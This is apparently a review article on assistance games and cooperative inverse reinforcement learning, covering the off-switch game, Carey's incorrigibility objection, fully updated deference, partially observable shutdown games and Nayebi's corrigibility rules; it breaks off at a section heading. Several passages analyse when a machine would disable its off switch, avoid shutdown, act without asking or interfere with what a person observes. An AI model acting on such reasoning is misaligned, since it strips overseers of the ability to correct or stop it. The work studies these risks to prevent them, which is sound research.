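# Assistance Games in Robotics and Human-AI Cooperation Research, and What Became of Their Safety Purpose

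## What an assistance game is and what it was for

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. It has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any software that acts. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn the goal while it helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first stated the model formally and used its own title, or CIRL for short, as the name of the game. One of the four, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, has since preferred "assistance games".

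They offered the game as a definition of the value alignment problem, which is the problem of making an autonomous system's aims match those of the people it affects. Researchers have since used it in robotics, shared control and cooperative video games, and it is now taught in the textbook and in university courses. How much of the original purpose remains in these uses depends on what that purpose was and which parts of the mathematics serve it.

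### Rewards, hidden states and inferred goals

AI designers usually specify a machine's objective with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines a reward function with a world that changes step by step. At each step, the machine observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

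In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the machine has to infer it from observations, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Any past observation might matter to the next decision, but a classic result shows that the machine doesn't have to keep its whole history. It needs only a probability distribution over the hidden states, called its belief, which it updates after each observation. POMDPs are still hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that MDPs can be solved efficiently, while POMDPs belong to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

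Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, which reverses the usual problem of computing good behaviour from a reward function. The Bayesian version begins with a prior, a starting distribution over possible reward functions, and updates it after each observed action. It assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

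Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in the obvious way of using IRL for value alignment, which is to have a machine watch people, learn what they value and pursue it. One is that the robot may adopt the inferred reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning and infers a desire for coffee would then try to get coffee for itself. Their fix was to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is.

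The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were learning from her. But watching someone make coffee quickly and well is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot is left on the heating plate, and a good pupil would ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL can't represent this teaching and questioning because it treats the human only as someone to observe.

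### The game, element by element

In an assistance game, the human is a player. Formally, a CIRL game is a Markov game (an MDP with more than one actor) with identical payoffs, defined by eight elements. The right-hand column gives each element for a small example from the 2016 paper, in which a person and a robot make office supplies.

| Element | Meaning | In the office-supply example |
|---|---|---|
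| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and the round number |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the stock, with no chance involved |
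| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the human sees | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The starting state and θ are first drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, earn the same reward and see what the other did. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to learn about θ from what the human does.

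Because the human and the robot have identical payoffs, both gain when the robot understands the human, so the designer need not write teaching or learning into either player's objective. Economists study a similar relation between an employer and an employee, the principal–agent problem, but there the employee has desires of his own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. That is a large assumption, because the game is defined with a machine that already pursues the human's payoff and includes no method for building one.

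Treating the human as a player also distinguishes the game from the earlier hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, which treats the person as part of the environment. Other details of the game have changed over the decade. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human acts first and the robot responds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, lets θ change from round to round and lets the assistant see the reward it has just earned, but not what another action would have earned. In all three versions, the human's action both produces reward and signals the goal, and the action that produces the most reward may not be the one that signals the goal best.

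### Why a belief is enough to act on

Cooperative games in which the players know different things are generally far harder to solve than POMDPs, because each player has to reason about what their partner has seen and what their partner thinks they have seen. An assistance game avoids most of this difficulty because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule of the form "if θ is this, do that", which the human applies to her own θ. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies the two players could adopt, so the two-player game becomes a single-actor problem in which only θ is hidden. This problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Solving a POMDP requires no information about the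 past beyond the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the robot's. In some optimal pair of policies, the robot's action therefore depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on those and θ. One reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected to the proof. Hadfield-Menell presents it again in his thesis.

The human can use this result because she knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has seen, so she can work out the robot's belief. She can then predict what the robot would believe after a given action, which lets her begin to teach it.

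Two problems remain. First, the coordinator has to choose among decision rules, and their number grows quickly. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at every step. Second, the solution assumes that the two players agreed on a joint plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both actors this way, since one of them is a person. Newer theory studies what players can achieve by learning instead. For their repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

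### Paperclips and staples

The office-supply game has two rounds. The human makes her two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes its batch alone. Such a game models apprenticeship learning, in which a robot first receives demonstrations and then works unsupervised.

Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever she values most at that moment. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above, and would make one of each only if θ is exactly one half. A robot that expects this expert behaviour sees two staples and infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the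 same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees her make two paperclips.

Now suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes the two items almost equally. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot takes this as a sign that θ is one half and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Giving up 0.02 on her own items therefore raises the total by more than four.

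In effect she is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips. The mixed outcome beats the staples when 51 exceeds 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446. It beats the paperclips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values she should make one of each, and the robot's replies are still correct when she does, so neither player has a reason to change. The example proves that expert demonstration is not always the human's best reply to a robot that expects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstration.

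The gain in this example is very small. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because the two strategies differ only when θ falls in a band that covers about a ninth of the range. The gain is larger in a simulation by the same researchers of a robot on a grid. A simulated human steers first while the robot infers which places are valuable, and then the robot takes over from a random position. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inference instead of the truth, over 500 randomly drawn goals. Hadfield-Menell reports that instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did. An algorithm played the human in every run, so the results measure what an ideal teacher could gain, not whether people teach this way.

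The robot's uncertainty about θ affects its behavior only while it can still learn more, and this matters more for safety than the size of the gain in the example. When the robot's turn comes, it is still uncertain but can learn nothing further, so its best choice is to act as though θ were certainly equal to the mean of its belief. Russell makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: if uncertainty about the objective can never be resolved, it averages out and leaves an ordinary decision problem with a fixed objective.

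### The reasons its inventors gave

The 2016 paper opens with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Its next examples are King Midas and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. The paper gives two reasons to solve value alignment. The first is that a solution has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity", for which it cites *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outstrip human intelligence. The second is short-term usefulness in designing AI systems that people can work with, and the paper names self-driving cars, personal assistants and human–robot interaction.

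Both purposes were there from the start, but the long-term one gets half a sentence, a citation, and the closing paragraph, which returns to Wiener and proposes machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". The funders were similarly mixed. They included DARPA, the American military's research agency, and Berkeley's Deep Drive Center, but also the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. The backers' worries are clearer in the institute's own records. The summary of *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, the institute's $342,727 grant to Russell, raises the prospect of AI systems that reason better than humans. An institute article on what it calls the King Midas problem reports a grant of over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project to start Russell's center.

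Russell's later writing puts loss of control first. In 2019 his book *Human Compatible* set out three principles for the design of machines:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it does not know what those preferences are.
3. What humans do is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

He had used similar wording in a January 2017 talk. The slides (Future of Life Institute, 2017) have "values" where the book has "preferences", and call human behaviour the "best" source of information, a weaker claim than "ultimate". Behaviour is a broad term here. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts requests, commands, permissions, inaction and even social structures as evidence.

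Russell's principles respond to a problem with the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. Outside artificial settings such as a game board, people will almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to acquire resources and to prevent interference that would stop it from achieving that objective. Russell connects this with Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. He stresses that this does not require machines to develop a will of their own, because a competent machine and an imperfectly stated goal are enough. A machine that is uncertain about the goal, and can still learn more about it, does not have the same reason to resist interference. The assistance game is Russell's mathematical model of such a machine.

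### Three tests

The three questions below are a test of whether later work kept this purpose. They were written for this report, and neither Russell nor his co-authors proposed them.

1. Is the person's goal hidden from the machine, and does the machine track it as a belief?
2. Does the machine's doubt lead it to defer, that is, to ask, to wait, or to accept a correction or a stop?
3. Do the authors give loss of control over capable systems as a reason for the work?

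Work that passes all three tests has preserved the safety purpose. If the hidden goal and the deference remain but the authors want them for something else, such as a more comfortable wheelchair or a better teammate, the purpose has been redirected. If the doubt no longer leads to deference, the purpose has been diluted, even if the introduction discusses risk. The third test can only judge what authors wrote. A roboticist short of space may leave out a worry that she holds, so "redirected" applies to the publication and not to her.

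The 2016 paper is an awkward case. It passes the first test by definition and the third by citing Wiener and Bostrom. For the second, it offers only a robot in the introduction that asks about the steam button. In the worked example and the simulation, the robot watches the human, estimates her preferences and then acts on that estimate unsupervised. No theorem in the paper concerns a robot that holds back. "The Off-Switch Game", published by the same four researchers the following year, proves one, showing that a robot unsure of the human's preferences has an incentive to let her switch it off.

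## Proofs that doubt about the goal makes a machine defer

Alan Turing suggested in his 1951 broadcast that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". By 2016, researchers disagreed about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Some argued that it has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so once it is switched off.

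Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled the dispute as a small assistance game and solved it in *The Off-Switch Game*. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2017, and the standard textbook now has its own version of the result. In *The Off Switch*, a talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell said the goal was to design incentives for artificial agents with "provable guarantees about the ability to shutdown the system".

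### One action and an off switch

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human, where U can be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options.

| Robot's move | What happens | Payoff to both players |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the switch | U |
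| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | The robot announces the action and waits, and the human allows it or switches the robot off | U if she allows it, 0 if she doesn't |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. If E is the average over the robot's belief, acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

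Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human stops the action in the bad case. The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected loss that the human prevents.

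The robot gains from waiting only if her choice depends on U. If lightning sometimes hit the switch instead, and the robot stayed on with probability p regardless of U, waiting would yield only 4p, which is never more than acting yields. The underlying result is a theorem from economics that free information never has negative value. The paper passes all three tests set out earlier, so it preserves the safety purpose.

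### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on four premises:

- The robot is really uncertain whether the action is good.
- Its prior includes the true goal.
- The human is reasonably rational.
- Waiting for her costs nothing.

The premise of a rational human is the easiest to doubt, because people make mistakes. Suppose the human in the worked example makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − ε and the bad one with probability ε. Deferring yields 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε, which beats acting only when ε is below one third. Deferring to a fairly careless person can still be better here because the robot has a lot to learn from her.

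A more confident robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. If it gives the good outcome probability 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and deferring to a perfect human yields 9.9, so deferring is better only if the human is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

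They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is σ² times a measure of how closely the human's decisions follow U, minus |μ| times the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more incentive to defer when it is less certain or the human is more competent, and less when μ is far from zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines when a robot should follow an imperfect person's orders.

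Waiting for a human usually lowers the payoff. If it does so by c, deferring in the worked example yields 8 − c and is the better choice only when c is below 4. Human error also reduces the benefit of deferring, so the robot defers when 12ε + c is below 4. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot defers when c is below 2.8. The more confident robot would defer only when c is below 0.2, even if the human never erred. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game hold only if getting human feedback doesn't lower the payoff.

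A designer might try to strengthen deference by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy signal of the customer's preference. The robot's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty, but the value it produced peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot is bad at picking which one to propose. They conclude that overconfident machines will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

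The game doesn't show whether advanced machines will doubt their goals, and there is no proof either way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that machines will by default treat their goals as settled. It also gives the best argument against that view, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a stable trait. In that case, the conjecture would hold only if the trait failed to carry over to situations unlike those in training.

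### A true goal that the prior leaves out

The premise about the prior is easier to miss, because a robot can be very uncertain and still violate it. Suppose the robot in the worked example gives probability 0.8 to +10 and 0.2 to +2, when the truth is −20. It is uncertain about U, but the action is good in every case it considers. By its own estimate, acting yields 8.4 and deferring to a human who errs with probability ε yields 8.4(1 − ε), so any chance of human error makes it prefer to act. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake.

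*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) made this the basis of the best-known technical objection to the off-switch result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supported the work. In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, and the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

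The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human recommends, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of these cases the true result is −50. That happens in 5 per cent of all games and contributes −2.5 to the average result. No other game can yield more than 2, so no strategy available to the human gives a positive expected result.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. With the faulty reward function, no value of θ makes shutting down the best choice, so the robot learns nothing from the order. Carey then hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order. Now the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This yields 1 from each of the nine sound robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9.

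The repair fails again if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works. Carey tries to remove the motive for this in two ways:

- He gives the robot a large reward for shutting down. A sound robot then shuts down as well, and nobody gets any benefit from it.
- He gives it the same reward for shutting down as it would expect for carrying on, an idea called utility indifference. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, the robot avoids it.

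Together, the games violate four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The conditions require a system to shut down when told to, not to prevent people from giving the order, not to try to cause its own shutdown, and to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown orders.

Carey objects that an off switch exists for when other safeguards have failed, yet the theorem makes it depend on the reward function, the prior and the robot's way of classifying actions all being free of critical errors. A sign error is a crude fault, and one could reply that any design fails if someone builds it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed wrong models as a subject for future work. But even checking the robot's predictions against the human's behaviour can miss a fault. If the robot can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, it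 will predict her choices perfectly and then carry out the worse one every time.

Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to damage or ignore this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other code is wrong. He expects that such a system could be described within the CIRL framework, so his objection is to relying on doubt alone.

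### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

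In the worked example, suppose the robot can disable the switch and find out by other means whether the action is worth +10 or −20. It would then act only in the good case, so this plan yields 8, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If she errs one time in ten, deferring yields only 6.8, so the plan is better. Once the robot knows the answer, it has no reason to consult her again. It also has reason to resist before it finishes learning, since being switched off now would prevent it from learning and acting later.

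None of this harms the human if the robot learns the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an absurd example of what happens otherwise. An AI has come to want a universe full of paperclips in people's favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it can do better by asking them the colour, ignoring the order and making the paperclips than by yielding, even though people left to themselves would get the colour right. The AI resolves a real doubt correctly, but people have no control at any point. The post argues that the same reasoning applies if the values the AI ends up with are 1 per cent off, or 0.1 per cent.

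Giving the machine a doubt that no observation could resolve wouldn't solve this because, as Russell pointed out, the machine would act on the average of the possible goals. It defers only if its doubt can be resolved, and then it may eventually resolve that doubt without the human.

The post claimed that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game, because engineers train these systems by gradual adjustment and can't write a goal into them. In an exchange printed with the post, Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods, as the game-playing program AlphaZero combines it with search. Yudkowsky granted that engineers can train systems to pursue simple goals in fully specified environments, such as board games, but denied that they can direct a system at real paperclips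 rather than the image of paperclips on a camera.

They also disagreed about whether learning preferences only moves the problem, since someone still has to write the rule for learning them. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess it, but a person can write a procedure for finding it and prove the procedure correct, and that is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule would be much simpler than a full statement of the preferences, but said that nobody has such a rule and that a machine with a slightly wrong one still has no reason to accept shutdown.

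Russell maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He described a machine that starts with a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and gradually converges as evidence comes in. If the prior gives some probability to the true goal, and human behaviour distinguishes that goal from the others, the machine stops deferring only once its goal matches the person's. Some defenders of assistance games accept this outcome, since a machine that has correctly learned what someone wants would be wrong to obey her every outburst, as in the example of the car and the toddler.

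If the prior leaves out the true goal, the machine will settle on a wrong one and stop deferring when the person most needs it to. Both objections therefore challenge the assumption that the prior includes the true goal. Carey shows what happens when the prior is wrong from the start, and Yudkowsky shows that later learning doesn't repair it. Russell's reply is sound if designers can write a broad enough prior and a sound rule for learning from people, but no theorem shows that they can. The learning rule matters as well as the prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a machine that interprets a person's actions as plain goal-seeking can stay unsure of her goal even when she acts perfectly.

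### When neither player sees everything

In the original game, the human knows U, and the robot has no information that she lacks. This assumption is least plausible for the machines that worry safety researchers most, which may have more sensors and work much faster than people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, lets each player see only part of the situation. It keeps the other favourable assumptions, including identical payoffs, free feedback, a single round and a perfectly rational human.

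In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it yields 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
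|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human learns nothing about the code. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Each version comes up half the time, so the pair earns 1 on average.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The legacy code earns +3 or −1. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses if it is 1.0. The average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of policies does as well. So a machine that shares the human's payoff exactly, and helps a perfectly rational human, should sometimes act without asking her.

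They also prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result. They prove too that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer, which is the core of fully updated deference.

Between these extremes, two obvious remedies, giving the human more information and giving the AI less, can each make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI runs one type of code without asking. Better information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, even when it makes the AI wait less often.

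Communication is similar. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. In the file example, it would tell the human which code it has, and the human would run only code that works, for an average payoff of 2. With a limited channel, more communication can instead make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

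Garber and colleagues argue that a policy that by definition earns the human the most can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A machine that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may therefore do something she would object to. They leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice. Their work keeps the safety purpose, since it is entirely about shutdown, but it shows that a hidden goal and a shared payoff don't guarantee deference.

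Garber and colleagues also describe related work by Emmons and colleagues (2024) on assistance games in which the human sees only part of the situation. In these games, the AI can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes, even though the two share the same payoff. The analysis assumes ideal players, so a better training method wouldn't remove this incentive.

### Deference as a rule

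Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds to these results by making deference independent of doubt. His machine has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their numerical weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

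In the single-round game with partial information, Nayebi proves that the best policy for such a machine is always to wait, whatever each player can see and however often the human errs. This follows easily because the machine's top objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off. In the worked example, where the human errs 40 per cent of the time, deferring yields 3.2 and acting yields 4, but Nayebi's machine still defers. He also proves that a machine can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and vice versa. To guarantee benefit, he has to assume that the human switches the machine off whenever its action looks harmful on the information she has, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

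Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make a machine meet all the conditions of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain a shutdown action, an action that replaces the machine's reward with a higher one, and disasters that the machine's reward function scores as positive. The result counts strongly against ordinary reward maximisers, but less decisively against assistance games, where the machine is meant to maximise the human's actual payoff, because the setup assumes that the reward function scores disasters wrongly. It amounts to Carey's case with the error in the reward from the start.

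Nayebi's design would protect against a wrong prior about the task, since deference no longer depends on that prior. But a machine that defers at every opportunity loses most of the autonomy that made it worth building, a difficulty Carey noticed in 2017 when he considered having an indifferent machine defer to the human as a tie-breaker. Nayebi wants to prevent loss of control, so the safety purpose survives. However, his machine would defer even if it knew the goal perfectly, so it does not use the mechanism Russell proposed, in which deference comes from doubt about the goal.

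The single-round theorem doesn't cover a machine that acts repeatedly, so Nayebi extends it to many rounds and to machines that create other agents. The extended theorem allows for objectives that the machine has learned imperfectly, and bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Its conditions are severe. Each safety margin has to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ and with the weights. Since no margin can be larger than the weights that make it up, the conditions can hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means that a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because it also raises the quantity that the margins have to exceed.

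Nayebi's guarantees also require that nobody changes the machine's objectives. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker may have altered will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The check becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, and he proposes that auditors test agents over limited periods.

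## Theory of how people teach and machines interpret

Nayebi's machine defers by rule, so it doesn't need to understand the person it defers to. A machine that defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants must interpret the person's actions correctly, since only those actions can resolve its uncertainty. After 2016, researchers tried to solve larger assistance games and to account for human mistakes, which led to a dispute about whether a robot should expect people to teach it.

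### A faster way to solve the game

The coordinator in the 2016 proof had to search through every rule that turns the human's goal into an action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that search. Exact POMDP solvers work backwards from the last step. At each step they apply a Bellman update, which values a plan as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

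A robot's plan specifies its response to each possible human action, so the solver can work out what each human action would lead to under each value of θ. The human knows θ and would choose the best action. Malik and colleagues build her choice into the update, so the solver searches only over the robot's actions. They prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

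They timed both updates on a cooking game with two ingredients, in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The new update also works with approximate solvers and with people who make mistakes, as long as a formula gives the probability of each human action from its value to the person.

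The solutions contain signals that nobody programmed. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. This would be wasteful if she were cooking alone, but it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup, since she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes. In games with three ingredients, these solutions always produced the right dish. When a robot using ordinary IRL was paired with a human who ignored its need to learn, it failed up to half the time.

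The gain depends on the human teaching the robot. Malik and colleagues also paired their robots with simulated humans who ignored the robot's need to learn. These pairs made the right dish about 70 per cent of the time if the human was otherwise rational and about 40 per cent if she wasn't, compared with more than 90 per cent when she taught.

Malik and colleagues justify the work on safety grounds, arguing that the harm done by an agent with the wrong goal tends to grow with its capabilities. Their robot keeps a belief about a hidden goal, but it never asks for approval or accepts an instruction to stop. It resolves its uncertainty by watching and continues cooking. By the tests set out earlier, the safety purpose is diluted, although the concern in the paper's introduction is close to the original one.

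### Actions as messages

A person who chooses an action to inform a robot has to guess what the robot will conclude from it, the robot has to guess what she guessed, and so on without end. The POMDP reduction avoids this regress by assuming that the person and the robot agreed on a plan beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which came a year before the faster update, avoids it by using a model that cognitive scientists had developed for teachers and pupils.

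In their model, the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best result the team can expect after that action, given her goal and the robot's current belief. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach perfection. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the same formula to update its belief about her goal.

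Q depends on what the robot will believe next, and that belief depends on Q. At each step, the solver therefore looks for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The person gets no reward for teaching itself, so she teaches only as far as informing the robot makes it more helpful.

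In the simplest example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, so it fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot that sees the same actions infers that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, and it makes soup.

The table below shows how often each of the two approaches succeeded with four possible recipes. In the IRL row, the human also ignores what the robot is learning, so the difference in success rates combines the effects of teaching and interpretation.

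| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

There may be more than one equilibrium of this kind. If a person has a blue button and a red one, pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", as long as the person and the robot both expect that meaning. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, but they leave open how a robot should do the same.

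The paper treats everyday coordination and the long-term safety of highly autonomous systems as a single problem, and predicts that progress on one will inform the other. The robot in its game has no way to ask a question, and the human cannot or will not name the recipe, so deference is missing here too, which weakens the game's safety purpose.

### When the robot wrongly expects teaching

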